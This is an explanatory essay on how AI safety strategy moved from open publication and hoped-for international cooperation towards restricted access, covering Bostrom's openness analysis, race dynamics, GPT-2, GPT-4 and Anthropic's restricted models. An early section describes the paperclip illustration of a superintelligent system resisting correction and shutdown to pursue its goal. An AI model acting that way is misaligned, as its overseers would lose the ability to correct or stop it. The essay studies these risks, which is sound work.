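# How AI safety strategy changed as international cooperation weakened

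## The early AI safety field and what its strategy took for granted

The AI safety field consists of the researchers, organizations and funders who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. It took shape between about 2005 and 2017, mostly in Oxford, London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Part of its work is technical research on how to build a machine that is more capable than people but still does what they want. The rest is strategy, meaning decisions about what to publish, whom to cooperate with, whether to involve governments and when to slow down.

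AI safety strategy depends on political and economic conditions. The field's founders planned when trade and scientific exchange between the United States and China were growing and hardly any government was interested in superhuman machines. Those conditions began to disappear around 2018. Many organizations in the field have since adopted a national security framing, which treats AI mainly as a matter of a state's safety and power relative to other states.

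### Who was in the field and what they feared

The worry dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine clever enough to improve its own design would keep finding further improvements and soon leave human intelligence far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit, in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, and it only later turned to the dangers that such a system would pose (Burden, 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's purpose as preventing a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The institute eventually renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

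The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known illustration of the danger. He imagined a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could make more of them by turning the Earth into a factory and stopping anyone who tried to interfere. Staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so a system could resist correction even if it had no malice and its task sounded harmless. The result is usually called loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests.

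Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its longest-serving researchers, describes an early programme that focused more on the ethics of human enhancement than on AI. That changed after Bostrom started a book on risks to human survival in 2009. Its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference on AI, and one of the speakers was Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was only months old. The people who intended to build advanced AI and the people who feared it knew each other from the start, and some belonged to both groups.

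The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others set up the Future of Life Institute in March 2014, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*. Much of the field gathered at meetings the institute hosted in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017. OpenAI joined the field in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory whose backers included Elon Musk.

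The early field was tiny. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, for grants to researchers, was about five times their combined annual budgets. Research on how society should govern AI came later still, when the Future of Humanity Institute launched its governance programme at Oxford in 2017. That group left the university in 2021 and continues as the Centre for the Governance of AI, while the institute closed in April 2024.

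### The world they planned for

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and over the next decade and a half its economy and science became more closely tied to America's. By 2016 American researchers were writing more joint papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other country. American and Chinese companies also did AI research in each other's countries. Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing produced one of the decade's most widely used neural network designs in 2015, while the Chinese search company Baidu ran an AI laboratory in California under Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor.

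Growing international cooperation looked to some like a long-term historical trend. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, traced a progression from hunter-gatherer bands to city-states, nation states, and then "multinational organizations, regional alliances" and global governance. If the trend continued far enough, it would lead to a singleton, a single decision-making body at the highest level that could solve global coordination problems. Bostrom thought this outcome more likely than not, though not necessarily good. In June 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, posted *Elites and AI*, a collection of opinions on whether the powerful would handle AI well. One reader replied that "increasing global peace and cooperation" was a reason to worry less about an arms race, and cited the psychologist Steven Pinker.

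Governments mostly left AI safety alone. The Obama White House held a series of workshops on AI in 2016, including one on safety and control. Its technology committee concluded that fears about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because general AI was at least decades away and the right policies for now were almost the same whether or not the fears had merit. Obama told *Wired* that future generations would be able to see such a machine coming "and figure it out". MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the committee's report "very promising", since the government had acknowledged the problem and recommended some long-term research.

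No single event ended this period, and there were earlier signs of trouble, such as Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. For AI the dates that matter most are these:

- **July 2017.** China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.
- **2018.** The United States shortened visas for some Chinese graduate students in June and put its first round of trade-war tariffs on Chinese goods in July. In November the Justice Department opened its China Initiative, a drive against economic espionage that reached into universities.
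- **2019.** Washington restricted exports to the telecoms company Huawei in May and to several leading Chinese AI companies in October.
- **February 2022.** Russia invaded Ukraine. Western governments answered with sanctions, and several froze scientific cooperation with Russia.
- **October 2022.** The United States imposed export controls, which are legal limits on sales to foreign parties, on advanced AI chips and chip-making tools bound for China.

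People in the field noticed the change early and hoped to work around it. *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, summarizes a June 2019 meeting in San Francisco with participants from most of the main safety organizations. Brian Tse, of Oxford's governance group, led the session on China. According to the session's summary, contacts between AI developers could potentially continue despite the tensions between states, especially since AI researchers everywhere shared practices and values. There was some evidence for this. Xi Jinping had offered to cooperate on AI the year before, and Baidu had become the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, an industry body, though it left in 2020. The summary also listed American tariffs, espionage prosecutions and new scrutiny of academic exchanges as obstacles, and linked them to a worry that even well-meant technical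 exchange might lead to uses that harmed another country's security.

### Four terms

A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models of its time. The term is newer than the period described here. Early authors instead wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks.

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and it comes mainly from advanced chips. Burden cites estimates that the compute behind leading systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, then about every six months until around 2015. The early institutes' research needed little compute, but by the end of the period, progress at the frontier required hardware that few organizations could afford and that states could withhold.

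In an AI race, each developer gains by finishing first and can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, identifies two current races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Most early writing about races applied to either kind, and writers easily extended arguments about companies to countries.

A lead is how far the front-runner is ahead of the next competitor, usually measured in months. In *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, the slides for a January 2017 talk, Bostrom guessed that the lead would be a couple of years if developers kept their work to themselves and a few months if they shared most of it.

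### Five assumptions

A strategic assumption is a belief about the world that a plan needs to be true if the plan is to work. The planner may well doubt it. Five of them underlie most of the field's early strategy:

1. Research is open, and should be.
2. The main actors share an interest in avoiding catastrophe and can coordinate to avoid it.
3. Governments are benign or absent.
4. Whoever leads can afford to pause.
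5. There is time to build institutions.

Nobody at the time published such a list, and its items did not all have the same standing. Openness was partly a description of how computer science worked and partly advice, and the advice was temporary. Bostrom recommended "openness for now", but also urged leading groups to develop the ability to withhold science and algorithms until sharing them was safe. Brian Tomasik went further in a 2013 essay for the Foundational Research Institute, and wondered whether people should talk much about AI arms races, since the talk might speed one up.

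Bostrom wanted to make it possible for the leading AI developer to pause. Safety might take significant extra work after the AI itself was finished, or a safe system might at first perform worse than a reckless one. Either way, the leader would need extra time, which it would not have if a rival were close behind. Bostrom therefore proposed that trusted leading groups coordinate their research or, better, pool it, and commit themselves credibly to sharing the benefits. A plan that simply counts on the leader to slow down leaves out this coordination. There was little support for slowing developers in those years anyway. The Future of Life Institute's stated view, which a think tank quoted to the White House in 2016, was that the way to win the contest between technology and wisdom was "not to impede the former, but to accelerate the latter". Seven years later, the same institute organized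 an open letter calling for a six-month pause.

Early authors disagreed openly about coordination, and *Elites and AI* includes both camps. Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher, argued that rivals had a shared interest because "if AI runs away and kills everyone, there's nobody who profits." A conqueror with the atomic bomb, by contrast, would have gained something. The economist James Miller had already described how that shared interest could fail, using the American and Chinese militaries as an example. Each can build superhuman AI slowly or quickly, and going slowly is safer for everyone. But if China goes slowly, the United States can greatly improve its chance of winning by hurrying, and if China hurries, the United States will not want to be left behind. So both hurry, even though they know the danger. Robin Hanson, another economist, called Miller's assumptions "quite extreme" without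 explaining why. Miller's argument does depend on the winner taking nearly everything and expecting to control what it has built, while Salamon's depends on the actors believing in the danger firmly enough to give up the prize.

Muehlhauser sided with the doubters. *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013) sets out a hopeful argument, in which AI gives visible warning, leaders respond and arms races prove surmountable, but by June his answer to the title's question was "probably not". MIRI then asked Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell researcher, to look at how policy-makers had handled comparable problems. Sinick was on record as saying that elites would manage AI risk about as well as people can. According to MIRI's summary, *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), the work led Sinick to call the 2008 financial crisis a "small but significant challenge"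 to that view, because the crisis hurt many of the people in power and they still failed to see it coming and prevent it. MIRI admitted that the evidence was thin, since it came from a few cases studied quickly. It was also unclear what the field could do about any of this. The forum version of Tomasik's *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* listed "improved trade, democracy" among the ways to avoid a race, but a group with a few million dollars could do little to bring about such broad changes.

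The assumption about governments got the least scrutiny, perhaps because the most ambitious plans did not involve them. In October 2013 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell called a meeting to question MIRI's strategy. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records the discussion, in which the sceptics included Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky said in summary that civilization "doesn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own", so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". This reflected a low opinion of governments, but the plan still depended on their not interfering while a few researchers solved the problem. Most of the published doubts were about whether officials would be competent. Fewer were about what a competent government might do with advanced AI for its own ends, although Bostrom had warned in 2005 that a single state could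 gain a decisive technological advantage and use it to harm the rest of humanity.

Even the pessimists tended to think there was plenty of time before AI arrived. Salamon's optimism rested partly on the thought that "probably we're not close to AI". When Yudkowsky explained to Karnofsky why ready-made safety results would not save a careless developer, he imagined that developer's project happening "30 years from now". Some estimates were shorter. Sandberg notes that Bostrom, in a 1997 paper, expected computers powerful enough for human-level AI to arrive between 2004 and 2024. Muehlhauser thought there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI would come without visible warning. The cryptographer Wei Dai, whom *Elites and AI* also quotes, thought mainstream elites might rush to slow AI down at the last minute, but that this would probably come too late to matter.

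## The arguments for and against open AI research

Open publication means releasing research findings, methods and code for anyone to read and use. It was already normal practice in AI when OpenAI launched in December 2015, but OpenAI's founders gave it a new purpose. They thought openness would make advanced AI less dangerous. Several people who shared their worries replied that it would increase the danger.

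### OpenAI's founding case

OpenAI's founders feared that a single company, most likely Google, would control the first AI to surpass human intelligence. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills". It promised to encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. The original text included a qualification, the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015) quoted those words on launch day in *OpenAI Announced*, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) also quoted them. The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

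Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-chairs, explained their reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, and said that everyone would be able to use it. Levy asked whether that would help a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, just as most people are good and can together contain the few who are not. He considered a single AI far more powerful than anything else to be worse, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

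Openness was therefore meant to keep power from concentrating and to make AI safer, since the AIs would hold each other in check. In August 2026 Altman was still warning that a handful of companies or people could control AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

### The careless developer

The best-known reply was *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published on his blog, Slate Star Codex, six days after the launch. Alexander quoted the Levy interview at length and objected that Musk and Altman were discussing who would use a superhuman AI as though using it would be easy. He argued that if anyone at all could control the first superintelligence, that would already be better than people had a right to expect.

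Alexander replaced Dr. Evil with two other developers, Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test it for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins if the two are otherwise evenly matched. The field had hoped to give Dr. Good an advantage by persuading the best researchers to work there. Publication removes that advantage. If Dr. Good's team discovers the principles, posts them online and then stops to test, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on without testing it, so the most careless developer determines how fast everyone moves.

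This argument is strongest if AI is hard to control and goes from weak to superhuman within weeks or months (a "hard takeoff"). If progress is slow and control is easy, there will be many roughly equal AIs and time to adjust them, and the main question will be who owns them. Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made most sense in that world, but thought the dangers it guarded against were mild compared with extinction. The government could break up a company that used AI to build a monopoly, as it had threatened to do with Microsoft. Alexander was not very worried about a government monopoly on AI either, since the United States had once been the only nuclear power and had mostly failed to press its advantage. The case against openness therefore also depended on the state restraining companies and not abusing its own lead.

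Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, defended open source AI against Alexander's criticism. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) hoped to turn public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects. He also expected the first human-level AI to need large computing resources, in which case a careless person with an ordinary computer could do little with the published code.

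### Gains in the short term

When Bostrom wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), he knew of no earlier academic work that directly addressed the subject. He distinguished between kinds of openness that have different consequences. A developer can share, to varying degrees, its source code, scientific ideas, data, safety techniques, knowledge of its systems' capabilities, or goals and plans. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and China's Baidu regularly presented their latest work and gave away some of their software, but even the most open laboratory did not let outsiders listen in on its research meetings.

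The short-term argument for sharing science and code is that software and ideas cost almost nothing to copy, so more people can use them if they are free. Bostrom expected only a small benefit from this, because so much was already public.

The long-term effect of openness on the speed of research is harder to judge. A company that cannot keep its discoveries to itself has less reason to pay for them. But the most talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish, and laboratories that share their results waste less effort repeating each other's work. Bostrom concluded that a single laboratory choosing to be somewhat more open would probably speed up progress, but that a rule pushing everyone towards openness might not.

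He thought faster progress would probably be good in the near term. Self-driving vehicles, for instance, might eventually prevent most of the 1.2 million road deaths each year. He was concerned about military uses, surveillance and job losses, but not enough to change that assessment.

### How openness tightens a race

Bostrom distinguished two long-term problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to make sure whoever has such systems uses them for the common good. OpenAI's founders had talked mostly about the political problem, and Alexander mostly about the control problem.

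Openness might bring advanced AI sooner, which would leave less time to solve either problem. Safety researchers publish most of their work anyway, so a general increase in openness would speed up the rest of AI research more than theirs. But Bostrom expected the effect on timing to be modest, and whether an earlier date is bad depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1 percent of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today might want superintelligence soon, in the hope that it would extend those people's lives. Avoiding extinction matters much more to someone who gives equal weight to future generations.

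The effect of openness on competition worried Bostrom more. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data, and more of them stay close to the front. The leader may then be unable to pause. Suppose that part of the safety work can start only when the rest of the AI is finished, and takes six months to design, build and test. A leader who is two years ahead can do this work and still finish first by a year and a half. A leader who is three months ahead would finish three months after a rival who skips it. Bostrom later guessed that the lead would be roughly two years under secretive development and three months under open development, so openness could determine whether the leader can do the safety work and still finish first.

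Bostrom also expected that, with enough rivals, at least one would go ahead without adequate safeguards. For example, if each rival independently had a 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 27 percent with three rivals and 88 percent with twenty. A larger group would also find it harder to agree on restraint.

A close race also makes it harder to choose a safer system that performs worse. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer with a close rival may lose the lead by using the safe one. A developer with a long lead could accept the slower speed for a while, and Bostrom hoped it would use that time to develop better safety methods or to secure enough global coordination to stop anyone from launching the faster, more dangerous kind.

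The argument doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a later essay, applies it to DeepMind and OpenAI, which both took safety seriously. According to the essay, competition from OpenAI made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been on its own, and OpenAI's published results made it easier for others to join the race, including some who might care less about safety.

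Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep each other in check. Competition among humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived alongside them. If developers all build on the same published code, their AIs may share a flaw, so openness could produce many systems that fail in the same way. A stable balance would probably also require a state strong enough to enforce the law on the AIs. Without one, people might resemble the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which had to attach themselves to a stronger power and hope that it won.

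### When only the last idea is missing

Openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolize the benefits of AI, which Bostrom counted in its favour. It also makes a singleton, or single global decision-maker, less likely. The lack of a singleton could be catastrophic if some future technology makes attack much easier than defence. If anyone can cheaply engineer a devastating microbe and nobody can afford to protect against it, every additional independent actor increases the chance that someone will release it. Weighing these effects by their contribution to existential risk, he judged the political consequences of a closer race to be negative overall.

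There is also a way in which openness could help a small group to take control. Bostrom explained it with a simple model in a footnote. Suppose that building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and that each idea arrives independently at a rate of *r* per researcher-year. Someone who works alone for *y* years finds any given idea with probability

*p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*)

and all *k* of them with probability *p*^*k*. A team of *n* researchers finds any given idea with probability

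*q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*)

and all of them with probability *q*^*k*. The team is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

Let *ry* be 0.1, which could mean one year of work at a rate of one idea per ten researcher-years. For a team of ten, *p* is then about 0.095 and *q* about 0.632.

| Ideas needed (*k*) | Lone researcher's chance | Team of ten's chance | Team's advantage |
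|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 times |
| 2 | 0.9% | 40% | 44 times |
| 3 | 0.09% | 25% | about 290 times |

If success requires only one idea, ten researchers have a 63 percent chance that at least one of them finds it, whether they work separately or together. If it requires three, a researcher working alone has to find all three, while different members of a team can find different ideas. The chance of success is then 25 percent for a team of ten, and less than 1 percent that any of ten researchers working separately succeeds.

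Publication reduces the number of ideas that each group has to find for itself. In a fully closed world, each group has to find all three ideas, but if everyone publishes, the first two soon become common knowledge and only the third is missing. The lone researcher's chance of finding the third is almost one in ten, whereas the chance of finding all three was less than one in a thousand. The large team is still more likely to succeed, but its advantage has fallen from about 290 times to 6.6. If the last idea sets off an intelligence explosion, the few people who found it could end up with enormous power.

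Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic. It leaves out hardware, so its conclusion holds only if anyone with the right idea already has access to enough compute to use it.

### What changes when compute is scarce

In 2016 Bostrom thought it unclear whether hardware or software would be the bottleneck. But according to OpenAI (2024), its leaders realized in early 2017 that AGI would require "vast quantities of compute" and billions of dollars a year.

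Scarce compute removes most of the advantage a lone researcher would gain from openness. Someone who has the last idea needed to build AI but no data centre must find a rich partner, and probably a large organization. Dr. Amoral needs a supercomputer as well as the download, as Alexander's story assumed. But scarce compute also weakens OpenAI's original case for openness, because publishing a method does not give everyone AI if only a few can afford to use it. Releasing a trained model's parameters, known as open weights, does more to spread AI, since running a model takes far less compute than training one.

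Bostrom had argued that if hardware was decisive, openness about algorithms would favour those who already had wealth and power over a laboratory that happened to make a discovery. He described computing power as fairly widely distributed, including internationally, easy to buy, and partly controllable by governments. Ownership has turned out to be more concentrated than that description suggests. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI.

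Still, no single company has most of the world's AI compute. Google leads with about a quarter of all that has been sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* The developers of frontier models don't use most of the supply either, although Epoch AI thinks their share could grow a great deal within a few years. Bostrom's point about governments has held up better. American export controls can stop a shipment of chips much more easily than they could stop an idea already in print.

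The argument about pausing still holds, but it applies to fewer developers. Publication cannot give a small laboratory the compute to catch up, but it can still reduce a leader's advantage over rivals that have enough compute. An agreement should be easier to reach with fewer developers involved. Current leads are short compared with the six months in the example. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that open models had been about four months behind closed frontier models since January 2026. If that gap held and a leader stopped for six months to do safety work, open models would catch up about two months before the work was done, and a closed rival might catch up sooner. The leaders' openness cannot fully explain such a small gap, because by then they kept many of their methods secret.

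Whether a developer can use a slower but safer system depends more on who has the chips than on who knows the algorithms. A developer with much more compute than its rivals can accept some of the slowdown from safety measures even if they all know the same algorithms, so publication does not remove its compute advantage. If the rivals have similar amounts of compute, though, sharing the algorithms removes one of the few remaining advantages that would let a developer slow down for safety, and Bostrom's original argument applies in full.

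### Why safety methods are different

Bostrom reached a different judgement for each kind of openness:

| What a developer shares | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good at first, risky near the end | Spreads useful techniques but shortens the lead |
| Data | Similar to source code | Often useful for only one application, and may raise privacy problems |
| Safety techniques | Good, if they reveal little else | Lets more developers and outside experts reduce the risk |
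| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Helps society prepare but may intensify the race |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good | Builds trust and reduces the pressure to hurry |

A developer that publishes a way to make AI more capable helps its rivals catch up, but publishing a way to keep AI under control makes those rivals less likely to cause a disaster, which benefits everyone, including the developer. It matters most that careless developers use such a method, and they are the least likely to invent it. Publishing the method does not guarantee that they will use it, especially if it slows their systems down, but it spares them the work of inventing it.

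Outside help is also more useful for safety than for capabilities. A developer who overestimates what an AI can do will find out when it fails at a task, but may get no such warning after overestimating its safety. Bostrom thought outsiders could correct this wishful thinking and might be more willing than a company's own staff to work on a problem whose solution benefits everybody.

Disclosing what a system can do, as distinct from how to build it, lets governments and the public prepare, but it can also spur rivals on. Bostrom noted that such disclosure would show a government exactly when and where to step in if it wanted to nationalize a leading project. Publishing the science and code makes nationalization harder because it spreads the knowledge across many groups and countries.

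It can be difficult to share only safety work, because outsiders may need details of an advanced system to test it, and those details can help a competitor. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, suggested that papers and data are less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper. A developer could also publish the code that defines an AI's objective and withhold the code that makes the AI good at pursuing it. Outsiders could then check what the system was for without being able to copy it. This suits systems whose designers write an explicit objective, but it is harder to apply to today's language models, whose behaviour emerges from training and is not defined by a separate piece of code. Krakovna also wanted the leading companies to agree on joint guidelines for what to share, but admitted that compliance would be difficult to verify.

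### Open at first, closed later

One reason Bostrom gave for being open at first was that, if advanced AI was far off, anything published in 2016 would probably have spread by the final stage of the race anyway. A developer could then get the early benefits of openness and avoid the later risks by closing its research at the right moment.

OpenAI's leaders had privately reached a similar view. Before the launch, Altman proposed that the board must approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In January 2016 someone wrote to Musk recommending Alexander's essay, and Musk forwarded the message to colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, replied that OpenAI should share less as advanced AI came nearer. He said OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still favoured sharing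 everything for the time being, because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, after Musk sued the company.

OpenAI's public promise also changed. In its 2015 announcement, OpenAI had spoken of distributing AI itself. By the time it had 60 full-time staff, it described its mission as building safe AGI and spreading the benefits as widely and evenly as possible.

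Bostrom saw a drawback in keeping the option to stop publishing. Rivals have less reason to cut corners to win if they believe that even the losers will share in the benefits of AI. Openness could help to convince them, but only if the developer cannot easily reverse it. A laboratory that plans to stop publishing when its work becomes valuable needs another way to convince rivals that it will share the benefits.

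## How developers moved from publishing to restricting access

OpenAI's leaders agreed privately in 2016 that they would eventually share less. They announced this in 2018, and by 2023 OpenAI was publishing almost nothing about how it built its best model. By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting some of their most sensitive models and findings, and the strongest models that anyone could download came from China.

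### Five kinds of restriction

Developers can restrict access in several ways, and each hinders different people.

| Restriction | What the developer does | Whom it mainly hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding methods | Keeps designs, training data or research results secret | Rival developers |
| Withholding weights | Runs the model on computers it controls and lets others send it requests | People who want to modify the model, remove its safeguards or study its inner workings |
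| Limiting users | Offers the model only to approved people or organizations | Everyone else, including most would-be attackers |
| Securing weights against theft | Protects the stored parameters from hackers and disloyal staff | Criminals, rivals and foreign intelligence services |
| Barring users by country or ownership | Refuses customers in certain countries, or companies controlled from them | Foreign companies and governments |

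A developer can use one kind of restriction without the others. OpenAI published the design of GPT-3 in 2020 but kept the weights private and sold access to the model. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and someone soon leaked them online. A company cannot recall copied weights the way it can cut off a customer, so withholding weights works only as long as they are kept secure.

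Fear of misuse, commercial interest and rivalry between states can all lead to the same restriction, and a company worried about its competitors may prefer to cite safety. Looking at whom a restriction hinders and what the developer gives up therefore helps to identify the motive. The motive is clearest when a company bars users by ownership. When Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership in September 2025, they lost access whether or not they were dangerous.

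### The first steps in 2018

OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles, in April 2018. It was still releasing most of its research, but wrote that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". It expected that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. This was close to Bostrom's advice to be open at first and to keep sharing safety work later. OpenAI gave no commercial reason for publishing less, although it expected to need "substantial resources".

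MIRI went further in November 2018, although it had no product and no large models. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), then its executive director, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

Soares worried that a better understanding of how to make AI safe might also help people make it more powerful. His example of a safe discovery was interval arithmetic, which keeps track of the possible error in a calculation. It makes the result more trustworthy but doesn't speed anything up, so MIRI could safely publish something like it. But probability theory was central to the invention of modern machine learning, and MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of discovery it would make. Soares also reported that researchers shied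 away from ideas that might be dangerous to share, and that they thought more freely in closed retreats. He doubted that outsiders would get much from half-formed results.

Soares worried less about criminals than about ordinary AI researchers, who might use MIRI's ideas to build AGI before anyone knew how to control it. Commerce and rivalry between states do not explain the decision, since MIRI had nothing to sell and Soares did not mention other countries. MIRI adopted the policy even though he expected it to hamper hiring, collaboration and fundraising, which makes his explanation believable. But the policy also prevented outsiders from judging whether the research was going well. In late 2020, MIRI announced that the research had largely failed.

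### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. It published a paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited the risk of misuse, such as fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

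OpenAI then released larger and larger versions of GPT-2 over nine months, which it called staged release. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman and colleagues (2019) explained that the intervals gave OpenAI time to analyse the risks and benefits as the models grew. Outside partners received the largest versions early. In tests with four ideologies, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. In a Cornell survey, the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the next-largest version.

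OpenAI published the full GPT-2 weights that November, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then others had released larger models, though a few developers had followed OpenAI's earlier example and withheld large models. OpenAI reported in its six-month follow-up that the company Hugging Face had decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had held back the large versions of a similar system.

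Fear of misuse is the most plausible motive for OpenAI's delay. The company withheld what a spammer would want, had no commercial product to protect, and lifted the restriction after testing the model. The delay could not have lasted much longer anyway, because other developers were catching up.

### GPT-4 and commercial secrecy

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

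Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says...*). He told Vincent (2023), in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change once the models made it easy to cause great harm. He said of OpenAI's original openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." His own view had changed less than this suggests, since he had told Musk in 2016 that OpenAI did not need to share its science.

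The details OpenAI withheld fit Sutskever's account. Anyone willing to pay could soon use GPT-4, so keeping its design secret did little to prevent misuse, but it made the model harder for rivals to copy. Someone who feared an AI race would have withheld the same details to stop careless developers from catching up, so we cannot infer the motive from the decision alone. Sutskever's words are the best evidence of it, and neither reporter quoted him on rivalry between states. Some people suspected that OpenAI had a legal motive, because the training data might include copyrighted material. Sutskever told Vincent that training data was technology and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out that the data included pirated material.

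Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI objected that people cannot judge where a model will fail if they don't know what it learned from. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for its secrecy. But she also saw valid concerns about the centralization of power, and said individual companies should not be making these decisions.

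### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published a full safety assessment, but did not offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that would use the model to secure important software. More than 40 other organizations received access. One flaw the model found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

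Anthropic made this decision mostly out of fear of misuse. It gave up general sales of its best model, and it is unlikely to have given Google access if it had mainly wanted to keep rivals away. Simon Willison, an independent software developer without access to the model, found the security risks credible and called the delay "a reasonable trade-off". Anthropic's written safety policy did not require the restriction, so this was the kind of company decision that Whittlestone had worried about.

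Anthropic also had commercial and geopolitical motives. It offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. All the named launch partners were American. Anthropic argued that the model's abilities made it more important for America and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". OpenAI made no such argument in its published explanations for withholding GPT-2 or the design of GPT-4.

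The restriction gave defenders a head start. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Also in June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. It was a model of the same class with safeguards, but a government order soon took it off the market for several weeks. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals who wanted its most capable models with fewer safeguards.

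### The cryptographic weaknesses

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement* (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they were restricting access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had also tightened security around their most capable models, and their secrecy now covered what a model had discovered as well as how to build one.

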